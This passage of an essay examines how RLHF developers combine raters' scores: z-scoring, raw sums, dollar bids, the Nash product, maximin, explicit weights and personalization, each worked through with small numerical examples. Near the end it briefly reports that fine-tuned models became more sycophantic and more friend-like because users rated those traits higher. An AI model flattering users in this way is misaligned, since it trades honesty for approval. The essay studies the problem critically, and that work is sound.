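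One objection to giving moral theories equal say is that some theories treat more decisions as important, and a theory can't be treated unfairly. This objection doesn't help Ben, because Ana is a person and can be treated unfairly. The fairness reading is therefore more plausible for raters than for the moral theories that the paper mostly discusses. But its defender still has to explain why counting Ben's larger numbers in full would be unfair to Ana.

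### The utility monster

Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism then seems to require that everyone else "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but it also gives a developer a reason to limit the weight of intense preferences.

Suppose changing the default from X to Y would lower 100 users' scores by 10 points each and raise a monster's score by 2,000, on a scale with no upper limit. The net gain in raw scores is 1,000 points. Centring alone gives the same result, because everybody has scored both responses. Z-scoring keeps X, because with two responses it amounts to a majority vote, which the monster loses by 100 to 1.

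Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the monster to illustrate the fairness reading. A developer can accept that the monster gains more and still refuse to count the whole gain. This argument fails on the other readings. If equal spreads showed how strongly people really feel, nobody could have stronger feelings overall than anyone else, so there could be no monster. If there were no fact about how people's feelings compare, the monster's gain couldn't be larger than anyone's loss. So a defender of z-scoring can't warn against monsters and also claim that z-scores measure how people really feel.

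A developer could also guard against monsters with something weaker than z-scoring, a cap on the standard deviation. The cap would shrink the scores of people whose standard deviation exceeds it and leave everyone else's alone, whereas z-scoring also magnifies small preferences, such as Dora's two-point gap between A and C. With a cap of 10, Ben's gain from C would shrink from 50 to 23, which is still more than Ana and Amy lose. A would win only if the cap were below about 6.

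An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) defends weighing one person's gain against another's loss, using only beliefs that most people share, such as that it is better for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly. If the scores mean what they appear to mean, that belief favours Ben when only he and Ana are compared. It doesn't determine how many small losses one great gain can justify, so it doesn't resolve the problem of the utility monster. But Ben is hardly a utility monster, since his scores are about seven times as spread out as Ana's, and Benjamin and colleagues found that some people spread their scores four times as widely as others even for the same items.

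Part of the horror of the example comes from how badly off the monster leaves its victims, which is a matter of levels rather than units. If we take the raw scores at face value, C leaves Ana and Amy at 85 and Ben at 70, so nobody ends up badly off. A leaves Ben at 20. Someone who cared about levels might think Ben was the one sacrificed, but centring removes the information they would need to see this.

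### A need beside a whim

Equal weight is hardest to defend when one person has far more to lose than another and no one would call her demands unreasonable. For example, Nadia takes a blood thinner and needs the chatbot to put warnings about drug interactions first, while Leo thinks warnings spoil the tone.

| | Warning first | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90 | 10 |
| Leo | 50 | 52 |
| Sum of raw scores | 140 | 62 |
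| Sum of z-scores | 0 | 0 |

The warning ranks first by a wide margin with both raw sums and centred scores. Z-scoring produces a tie, and one more user with Leo's taste would be enough to remove the warning.

One defense of z-scoring is to set each person's scale from a longer history. If Leo's scores elsewhere have a standard deviation of 20, his two points shrink to 0.1 of a standard deviation, and Nadia's preference easily outweighs his. But if Leo uses the chatbot only to write captions for his holiday photographs, and all his scores lie between 50 and 52, his whim keeps its full weight. A longer history only lets us compare Leo's whims with his own needs, so it can't distinguish his whims from Nadia's needs when he has no needs that the chatbot serves.

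The other reply is to keep safety out of the sum. The developer could require the warning regardless of anyone's scores and use z-scores for things like tone. This is sensible, but it gives up equal weight where the most is at stake, and somebody has to decide what counts as a need. A user with dyslexia who struggles with long paragraphs has a stronger case than Leo and a weaker one than Nadia, and a rule with only two categories can't reflect that.

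Raw sums don't solve the problem either. They favour Nadia because of the numbers she and Leo happened to write. If Leo had expressed the same mild irritation with a 0 and a 100, the raw totals would have been 90 for the warning and 110 against it. Nadia might also not know about the interaction and give both answers 70, in which case no rescaling of her scores could protect her.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, takes a principle for such cases from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is something a person is owed, so its strength can differ from the strength of a preference. Leo may hate warnings and still have only a weak claim to be spared them. On this view, Nadia and Leo matter equally as people, but giving their scores equal weight would be unfair because their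 claims are unequal.

The talk also argues that fairness requires some randomness in AI systems' decisions. If Nadia's claim were nine times as strong as Leo's, always siding with her would give his claim no respect, whereas a lottery could give him his way one time in ten. That seems reasonable when they want different tones, but wrong for the warning, because leaving it out one time in ten could kill her. A developer who accepts the principle for mild claims still has to let serious harm override it.

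*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) also treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims. It argues that developers must be able to justify how AI systems operate to the people affected, who have different beliefs about value, and that the right principles are those that a fair process produces. This doesn't supply an exchange rate between Nadia and Leo, but it does require developers to justify the rate they choose to both of them. That their scores have the same spread after rescaling is a poor justification to offer Nadia. The demand for justification mainly concerns the fairness and agreement readings, because a fair process can settle which rule people should live under but can't make it true that Leo's two points hurt as much as Nadia's 80.

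### Expensive tastes

A low average also raises the question of whether someone who is hard to please should get more because of it. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes and another is a poet with humble needs. To give them all equal welfare, he must leave extra money to both the blind child and the playboy. The extra money for the blind child seems fair, but few people think that expensive tastes entitle the playboy to more.

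Suppose a chatbot user named Carla scores three responses at 60, 70 and 80. After a year of reading great prose, she scores the same responses at 10, 12 and 14. Her z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 both times.

| What the developer does | What Carla's new taste changes |
|---|---|
| Adds raw scores | Her influence falls to a fifth |
| Adds centred scores | Her influence falls to a fifth, and her low average disappears |
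| Adds z-scores | Her influence stays the same, and her low average disappears |
| Improves answers for the lowest average first | She moves to the front of the queue |

Z-scoring handles fussiness fairly well. Carla neither gains nor loses by becoming fussier, whereas a developer who compared levels would reward her for it. But suppose Carla is blind, and gives the same low scores because the chatbot describes photographs badly. Dworkin's example suggests that she now has a claim to more, but z-scoring gives her exactly what it gave the connoisseur. Raw sums do worse, because they cut her influence to a fifth when the service is already working badly for her.

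Some egalitarians, including G. A. Cohen, have replied to Dworkin that the answer depends on whether people are responsible for their tastes. Carla chose her year of reading, but an editor whose job has made clumsy sentences painful may have had little choice about that. If these egalitarians are right, the developer would need to know how each user became hard to please, which can't be learned by rescaling the scores.

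Dworkin also describes two people, Jack and Jill, who rate how successful their lives are, using labels from "total failure" to "very great success". They might use the labels differently. He treats this as a translation problem that further conversation could in principle solve, and then assumes it has been solved. Jack and Jill have equal resources, similar health and about the same day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, ordinary life is valuable, while Jill thinks such a life is a failure, so he rates his life high and she rates hers low. Dworkin sees no reason to move resources from Jack to Jill, because they differ in what they believe about their lives rather than in how their lives are going.

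Jill's low rating doesn't come from strict use of the scale or from bad treatment. Centring gets the right result for users like her by discarding their low averages, but this gives little support to the factual reading. Even if we translated Jack's and Jill's ratings correctly, we still would not know what either of them is owed.

Dworkin then considered something very close to normalization, in which each person compares their present life with the best or the worst life they can imagine, so that differences in their standards cancel out. He objected that the two comparisons can conflict. If Jack thinks his life much better than the worst and much worse than the best, while Jill thinks hers close to both, Jack is worse off when compared with the best life and Jill is worse off when compared with the worst. Using the whole range doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both give the worst life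 0 and their present life 50. Jack dreams of explaining the universe's origin and gives his best life 1,000, while Jill has no such dream and gives hers 60. Range normalization then puts Jack at 0.05 and Jill at 0.83, so he looks far worse off because he dreams of a much better life.

According to Dworkin, we should count how much a person can reasonably regret. People can reasonably regret lacking a fair share of resources, but not lacking supernatural powers. We must know what a fair share is before we can apply this test, so we can't work out what is fair by comparing people's satisfaction. Similarly, Carla the connoisseur can't reasonably complain that the chatbot writes worse than Tolstoy, but a blind user can reasonably complain if sighted users get accurate answers about their photographs and she doesn't. The developer therefore needs a view about what users are owed before treating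 a low average as a reason to act.

### People who have learned to expect little

The opposite problem arises when people are easy to please because they have learned not to ask for much. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster worried that people's wants can adjust in the same way to what they can get, which makes satisfying those wants a doubtful measure of how well a society treats them. Amartya Sen made a related point, that people in long-standing poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want nothing that seems out of reach. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences.

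Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of a later book by Dworkin, reports Sen's example that men usually grow up with higher expectations than women, so it takes more to satisfy them to the same degree. If an hour of work on a service raised men's satisfaction by 2 points and women's by 4, a developer who wanted to raise both by 20 points would spend ten hours on the men and five on the women. The women would get less because they had learned to expect less.

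Suppose Thandi writes in a language that chatbots have always handled badly. She scores three poor answers at 88, 90 and 92, because any usable answer pleases her. Paul is used to excellent service and scores three much better answers at 40, 50 and 60. Raw averages make Thandi look well served and Paul look neglected. Paul's scores are also five times as spread out as Thandi's, which gives him five times her influence on a raw sum. Centring alone doesn't change that ratio. Z-scoring gives them equal influence, which helps Thandi.

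Centring stops the developer from helping Paul first because of a misleading comparison of levels. But it doesn't show that Thandi is the one who needs help. If she had never adapted, and had scored the same answers at 8, 10 and 12, her centred scores would have been the same. In an earlier essay, Gabriel argued that where norms of justice apply to AI systems, they require particular attention to the worst-off. A developer can't identify those people from z-scores, and Thandi's case shows that raw scores may point to the wrong people. In her case, the share of wrong answers in each language would be a better guide.

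Adaptation can also make small gains look large. If Thandi's score jumps from 50 to 90 because the chatbot finally spells her name correctly, a developer who adds raw scores can raise the total with little effort, without improving the other answers she gets. Dividing by her standard deviation would reduce the effect of that jump, but it would not make the spelling of her name more important or improve the other answers.

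This objection applies to all three readings. On the factual reading, even an accurate comparison of Thandi's and Paul's satisfaction would be a bad guide to how well the chatbot serves them. On the fairness reading, Thandi gets an equal say but asks for very little. On the agreement reading, a compromise isn't obviously fair when one side has already learned to settle for less. Nozick asked whether it would be all right to breed slaves "who would be contented with their lots". Z-scoring would give each of them as much say as anyone else over the options on offer, and they would feel no need for other options.

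### Whether better evidence exists

The remaining premise is that the scores contain no better evidence of how strongly people feel. Even if it is true, it doesn't lead to z-scoring, because the spread that z-scoring removes is itself evidence. In the earlier model of scale use, a person's standard deviation is σ = a·σₑ, where a is the slope of their scale and σₑ is the spread of their experience. Taking logarithms gives

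log σ = log a + log σₑ.

Suppose scale use and experience vary independently between people, both logarithms follow a normal distribution, and a share λ of the variance in log σ comes from real differences in experience. The best estimate of a person's σₑ is then proportional to σ^λ, and one of that person's points is worth an amount of experience proportional to

σ^λ / σ = σ^(λ−1).

If λ is 0, a point's value is 1/σ, as in z-scoring. If λ is 1, everybody's points have the same value, as in a raw sum. If λ is 0.5, one of Ana's points offsets about 2.7 of Ben's, so C wins, because A needs each of Ana's points to offset at least 3.6 of Ben's. A wins only if λ is below about 0.36, which means that more than about 64% of the variance comes from how people use the scale.

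A developer who z-scores because evidence is lacking is therefore estimating that λ is zero, but a lack of evidence is no more reason to choose zero than one or any value in between. This is a serious fault on the factual reading, but not on the fairness reading, which doesn't depend on an estimate. On the agreement reading there is no λ to estimate, but the developer then needs to argue that no such fact exists, and showing that it is hard to measure isn't enough.

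A developer can't infer λ from ordinary ratings, but may know other things about people. Dworkin thought that conversation could show what Jack and Jill meant by their labels, and a developer can ask users why they gave the scores they did. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) similarly argue that the right way to combine moral theories depends on how much information there is about how they compare. MacAskill and Ord are two of the three philosophers who argued for variance normalization. Applied to raters, their approach would make z-scoring a fallback for when nothing is known about how raters' feelings compare.

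Someone who holds the fairness reading could answer that each person should have the same influence, however much the developer learns. One can defend that position to both Ana and Ben, who are choosing a tone for everyday answers. It is much harder to defend to Nadia once she has explained that she gave the second answer a 10 because it left out a drug that could make her bleed.

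## Alternatives that state the comparison openly

A developer who thinks Nadia's 80 points should outweigh Leo's 2 must combine scores by a rule other than z-scoring. Nearly all of the several available alternatives still compare people, but users can see the comparison and dispute it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several newer methods make the aggregation rule more explicit than ordinary reward modelling does, though some of this work is not yet settled practice.

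### Willingness to pay

Money could serve as a common unit. Each person states the most they would pay to get one response instead of another, and the developer picks the response with the highest total. Whitfill and Slocum told their labelers to name the amount above which they would rather keep the money and accept the worse response. Nobody actually paid. The labelers said that naming a price took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing a response.

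Suppose Ana, Amy and Ben would each pay 10 cents per point. Ben would then pay $5.00 to have C instead of A, while Ana and Amy would together pay $1.40 to keep A, so C wins. If Ben has little money and would pay only 2 cents per point, his bid falls to $1.00 and A wins, even though having C instead of A matters as much to him as before.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility no matter how many dollars they already have. This lets them treat the size of a person's bids as the strength of that person's preferences. Adding up different people's bids requires a further assumption, that a dollar adds the same amount of utility for everyone. The argument for redistribution that Robbins criticised assumes instead that a dollar adds less utility for the rich.

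A developer who shares that belief can adjust the bids. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/income. Suppose Ana and Amy each earn four times as much as Ben. His $1.00 then counts as much as $4.00 of theirs, and C wins again. This formula compares people just as the one it replaces does, but Ana can read it and object.

The evidence that bids carry useful information is fairly good. In Whitfill and Slocum's small test, two models gave different answers to only three prompts, so a labeler could judge each model as a whole. Training on bids picked the model the labeler preferred in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, against 83.3 percent for ordinary preference training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, bids were right 92 percent of the time and plain choices 33 percent. Plain choices do worse because they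 count a corrected medical error and a tidier sentence equally, as one win each.

A larger experiment with real bids and ordinary training had similar results. The model trained on bids favoured the right response in 51.6 percent of new pairs, hardly more than the 51.1 percent for the model trained on choices. With each pair weighted by its bid, the model trained on bids scored 56.7 percent and the other 52.8 percent. The model trained on bids did worse on differences of style, which labelers presumably valued less.

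These results concern trade-offs between prompts. The small test checks each outcome against one labeler's preference at a time, so it can't show whether a dollar from one labeler is worth as much as a dollar from another.

### Dividing the bids "without loss"

Whitfill and Slocum cite a theorem to show that dividing each labeler's bids by that labeler's standard deviation is "without loss". It concerns two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, that score a response y to a prompt x. They represent the same preference between models exactly when

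r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The developer can centre the rewards for each prompt separately, because b can differ between prompts, but must multiply all the rewards by the same a. Five labelers with five different standard deviations would give five values of a, where only one is allowed.

Dividing each labeler's bids by their standard deviation can distort comparisons even if the labelers agree about everything, because each training example came from only one labeler. Suppose one labeler gets medical prompts and values two improvements at $2 and $6, while another gets greetings and values two improvements at 20 and 60 cents. The standard deviations are $2 and 20 cents, so both labelers' bids become 1 and 3. The 60-cent improvement to a greeting now counts as much as the $6 improvement to a medical answer, though asking for bids in money was supposed to prevent this.

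The theorem is about a single preference, so it fits Whitfill and Slocum's stated aim of estimating the developer's preference. The division could also fit that aim if the five labelers are instruments for measuring that preference and have seen comparable examples, but the theorem doesn't support that assumption. The practical reason for the division is that some of the labels measure value relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars, so the data need converting to a common unit.

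If the labelers are stakeholders who disagree, the theorem doesn't apply, and the five divisors determine how much each labeler's scores count relative to the others'. For Ana, Amy and Ben, A wins after the division no matter how much each of them would pay per point. The division thus removes the advantage of being rich, but also the evidence that Ben cares more.

### The Nash product

Some rules don't need a common unit. The best known comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining (Nash learning from human feedback is unrelated, apart from the name). *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) sets out the problem with two ingredients, the combinations of utilities that the parties can reach together and the fallback utility dᵢ that each party i gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the fallback:

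(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂) · … · (uₙ − dₙ).

If Ben multiplies all his utilities by ten, including his fallback, every product becomes ten times as large and the winner stays the same. Rescaling each person's utilities separately therefore doesn't affect the result, but moving the zero point can change the winner, as the products for Ana, Amy and Ben show.

| Zero point | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
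| A score of 0 for everyone | 169,280 | 243,000 | 505,750 | C |
| Each person's worst option | 0 | 250 | 0 | B |
| 84 for Ana and Amy, 0 for Ben | 1,280 | 1,080 | 70 | A |

The last row would apply if Ana and Amy could get an answer worth 84 from another chatbot and Ben had no alternative. The rule then favours Ana and Amy because they have less to lose if the bargain fails. That is a realistic prediction of how people bargain, but an odd reason for a developer to give Ben the answer he likes least.

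B wins in the middle row only because A leaves Ben at zero and C leaves Ana and Amy at zero. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with a welfare of zero makes the whole product zero. The rule does not work for negative welfare, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines it only for strictly positive utilities. B's win also depends on the system always giving everyone the same response. If the system can randomize, giving A two thirds of the time and C one third yields expected gains of 4.67 each for Ana and Amy and 16.67 for Ben, and the product of these gains is 363, compared with 250 for B.

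Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of log(uᵢ − dᵢ), in which a small gain for person i has a weight of 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ). The rule therefore counts equal percentage gains above the fallback equally across people. With the fallback at a score of 0, switching from A to C lowers Ana's and Amy's scores by 7.6 percent each and raises Ben's by 250 percent. A person's weight in the Nash product depends on how far they already are above the fallback, rather than on the spread of their scores, as in z-scoring.

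*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses the Nash product as the goal for a system that learns from several users' choices. It cites a 1979 result by Kaneko and Nakamura, which it summarizes as showing that only the Nash product follows unanimous preferences, respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives, treats everyone symmetrically and changes continuously. A plain sum also meets these four conditions, so the result must also require that rescaling one person's utilities never changes the outcome. The product avoids Sen's theorem because it holds the zero point fixed and applies only to people above it.

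Ignoring each person's scale can put people who dislike risk at a disadvantage. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two people divide a pie. One gets utility x from a share x, and the other gets √(1 − x) from the rest. The product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), is largest when x is two thirds. The second person gets only a third because their utility rises steeply at first and then flattens, which is how economists represent dislike of risk. If a developer measured utilities with gambles, cautious users would do worse than bold ones for a reason unrelated to the quality of the answers.

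The same paper describes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes people's gains equal as fractions of the most each could have gained. The paper says this solution lacks Nash's invariance to scale, which seems to be a slip, because dividing each person's gain by their largest possible gain cancels their scale. The solution does lack independence, since the largest possible gain depends on which options are available. If gains are measured from each person's worst option, the fractions are range-normalized utilities. No single response makes these fractions equal for Ana, Amy and Ben, but B does best for the person who gains least, whose fraction is 0.2, compared with 0 under A and C.

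Language-model training already uses versions of the product, though not yet to settle conflicts between users. *GTAlign* (2025) multiplies the user's welfare by a measure of the model's own welfare and takes the square root. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that uses bargaining to weight the objectives. At each step, it looks for weights that make each objective's weight times its improvement from the combined update equal to about 1, so an objective measured on a scale ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight. The fallback is the current model, which remains if the program makes no update.

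Using the current model as the fallback would spare a developer from finding a zero point for each user, but as long as everyone gets the same fixed response, the winner is whichever response the developer happened to start with. If A is the default, any change hurts Ana and Amy. If C is the default, any change hurts Ben. If B is the default, moving to A hurts Ben and moving to C hurts Ana and Amy.

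### Maximin training

Maximin is the rule of helping the worst-off person, which picked C from Ana, Amy and Ben's raw scores but B from their z-scores.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the rule into language-model training. The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

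One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators and compared the trained models with the original model on 50 prompts. The figures show how often each group's judge preferred the trained model.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

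Ordinary training left the small group worse off than the original model did. Maximin helped the small group without hurting the large one, but with only 50 prompts, differences of several points could be due to chance. The two groups' preferences also may not have conflicted sharply. In a smaller experiment, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both.

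The method has a more basic problem in deciding which group is worst off, because it learns each group's rewards from pairwise choices, which depend only on differences between rewards. If we add 100 to all of Ben's scores, they become 120, 130 and 170 and predict the same choices. But Ana and Amy now have the lowest scores, so maximin picks A. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine users' rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. They note that this rules out both maximin and the Nash product.

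The level of a group's rewards in this kind of training is a by-product of how the reward model was built. A developer could instead set the levels deliberately, for example by using sample answers the way surveys use calibration questions. The developer could also measure each group's reward as a win rate against the original model, as Chakraborty and colleagues did in their evaluation. A group at 45 percent would then count as worse off than one at 55 percent. That comparison is debatable because a win rate measures how often people prefer the new model, not how strongly, but the developer would have chosen it deliberately.

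Even when levels are comparable between people, the usual data may not be enough. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but maximin and the Nash product both prefer the first response. A developer who has only a single comparison from each annotator can't tell which response such rules should favour.

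Maximin is also less effective when the minority is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that maximin brought the groups close to parity only when the minority supplied at least about 20 percent of the data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's choices, so a small group gets an inaccurate model, and training then optimizes for a poor estimate of what the group wants. Their method learns a set of shared traits from everyone's data and estimates only the weights on those traits for each group. It raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with the earlier method.

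Even with better estimates of each group's reward, we still need a basis for comparing the levels between groups. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the lowest-reward group is the one with the least decisive preferences, meaning the group for which probabilities proportional to e^reward are the most evenly spread over the responses. If we applied that test to the raw scores in our example, Ana and Amy would count as worse off than Ben, because only 7 points separate their best response from their worst.

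Maximin also gives great power to anyone with low scores. Suppose Dora, the strict scorer, joins the others and gives A, B and C scores of 22, 21 and 20. The lowest score is then 20 under A, 21 under B and 20 under C, so B wins. Because Dora prefers B to C by one point, Ben gets an option he scores 40 points lower than C. That may be defensible if Dora is badly served, but not if she only marks strictly, and we can't tell which is true from her scores alone.

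### Explicit weights

A developer can also choose the exchange rate between people's points directly and publish it. For Ana, Amy and Ben, C wins if one of Ana's or Amy's points offsets fewer than about 3.6 of Ben's, and A wins if it offsets more. Someone who dislikes the result can then see which exchange rates they would have to argue for.

Shirali and colleagues hold that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification. Few would disagree, but people can be weighted equally in raw scores, z-scores or dollar bids, and these are three different rules.

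A group's share of the data also acts as a weight, and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that learning each group's rewards separately narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment. So anyone who publishes an exchange rate between people's scores should also publish the unit of the scores, the factor applied to each person or group, and the number of ratings each supplied, so that outsiders can work out how much a person's point counted.

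If nobody can defend a single rate, the developer can rerun the ranking under several rates and report which conclusions change. In the running example, the choice between A and C changes with the normalization and with whether the unpopular response D is on the list. Under any positive weights, however, C beats D, and B never has the highest weighted sum.

Retraining a large model for every possible rate would take a lot of compute, but a developer can often find the break-even rate from existing results. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a single reward model trained with the first group twice as large as the second achieved win rates of 57.8 percent for the first group and 44.0 percent for the second. Maximin achieved 57.5 and 60.0 percent. With maximin, the first group loses 0.28 points and the second gains 16, so maximin is the right choice unless a point for the first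 group counts more than 57 times as much as a point for the second. On another of their datasets, the first group loses 1.05 points and the second gains 4.28, so the break-even rate is only about 4. Both of these differences are small enough to be chance, so a developer who published the rate would also have to publish its margin of error.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, carried out what amounts to a sensitivity check with real users. They invited back 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier, and each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

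- an unmodified model
- a model that received a description of the user in its prompt
- a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences
- a model fine-tuned to each user's own preferences

Participants ranked the four, rated them out of 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. Rankings give each person one vote on each topic, while ratings weigh people by the points they give and bids by the dollars they offer.

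The ratings, bids and rankings all put the models in the same order. The personalized model, fine-tuned to each user, came first, followed by the pooled model, the unmodified model and the prompted model. A developer can therefore say that fine-tuning beat prompting in this study without first deciding how to compare people. There is weaker evidence that the personalized model beat the pooled one. Its lead was statistically significant in the ratings (1.46 points), borderline in the bids (10 cents) and not significant in the rankings.

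Pairwise data need their own checks. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two responses switch order in the ranking when a third response rises from 2 to 4 percent of the sample. A developer can vary the mix of responses and the assumed inverse temperature to see whether the top-ranked response changes.

These checks don't determine which rate the developer should choose. The developer could ask the people affected, but the usual questions may miss what they care about. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that some priorities concern a decision rule as a whole. For example, Ben might accept losing on tone if he usually got his way on medical questions, but object if he lost on everything. No comparison of two responses to one prompt can record that. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons can completely erase some of these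 priorities. They propose asking people to state their priorities directly, then using those priorities to interpret their choices.

Publishing a rate also gives people a reason to exaggerate their scores, so explicit weights work best when they apply to groups or to measurements that individuals can't easily inflate.

### Personalization

A personalized system can avoid much of the conflict by giving A to Ana and Amy and C to Ben. This is the best solution when users' outputs are separate, but users of the same system still share its parameters, training data and safety rules.

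In the personalized model that Kirk and colleagues tested, users still share much of the model. Each user has ten learned vectors, which the model reads before the user's prompt. These vectors combine components common to all users, using separate weights for each user. The vectors and the language model's own parameters are trained together on everybody's choices. The training objective adds up users' losses, and this sum settles any conflict over the shared parameters. Pooled fine-tuning raised the average rating by 4.33 points over the unmodified model, and personalized fine-tuning raised it by 5.78, so about three quarters of the improvement needed no information about the individual.

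Unwanted changes can also affect every user. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend instead of a tool. On average, users gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits. A user who dislikes flattery starts from a model that other people's ratings have made more flattering, and has only those ten vectors to correct it.

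Training data are scarce as well. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, each user supplies too little data to fit a separate model, so personalized methods place everyone's rewards in a shared space with few dimensions. Someone whose tastes don't fit that space gets a poor approximation, much as PEBS makes unusual raters look more ordinary than they are. More data would help. In the bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use for separately trained reward models, the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with 100 comparisons can expect about three times the error of a group with 900. The developer must again weigh one group's gain against the other's to decide which should get the next hundred labels.

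Safety rules are the hardest to set separately for each user, because one user's answer can affect other people. A locksmith who asks how to open a certain lock would like full instructions. If a burglar gets the same instructions, the person harmed is the lock's owner, who may never have rated a response. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better than personalization when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. In their survey, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also report a worry that personalization narrows what people read and reinforces their existing beliefs, and they note that some researchers want to limit how far it goes. Any such limit applies both to users who want it and to users who don't, so the developer must again weigh one group's preferences against the other's.

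### The rules compared

| Rule | Comparison it requires | Winner for Ana, Amy and Ben | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total willingness to pay | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | C if all pay the same per point, A if Ben can pay much less | Favours the rich |
| Willingness to pay divided by each person's standard deviation | Bids with equal spreads reflect equal stakes | A | Discards differences in how much people care |
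| Nash product | Equal percentage gains above a zero point count equally | C with zero at a score of 0, B with zero at each person's worst option | The choice of zero point can decide the winner |
| Maximin | Levels are comparable | C on raw scores, B on z-scores | One strict scorer can decide for everyone |
| Explicit weights | A published exchange rate | C if one of Ana's or Amy's points offsets fewer than 3.6 of Ben's, otherwise A | Somebody has to choose the rate and defend it |
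| Personalization | None for separate outputs, an exchange rate for whatever users share | A for Ana and Amy, C for Ben | Leaves conflicts over parameters, data and safety rules |
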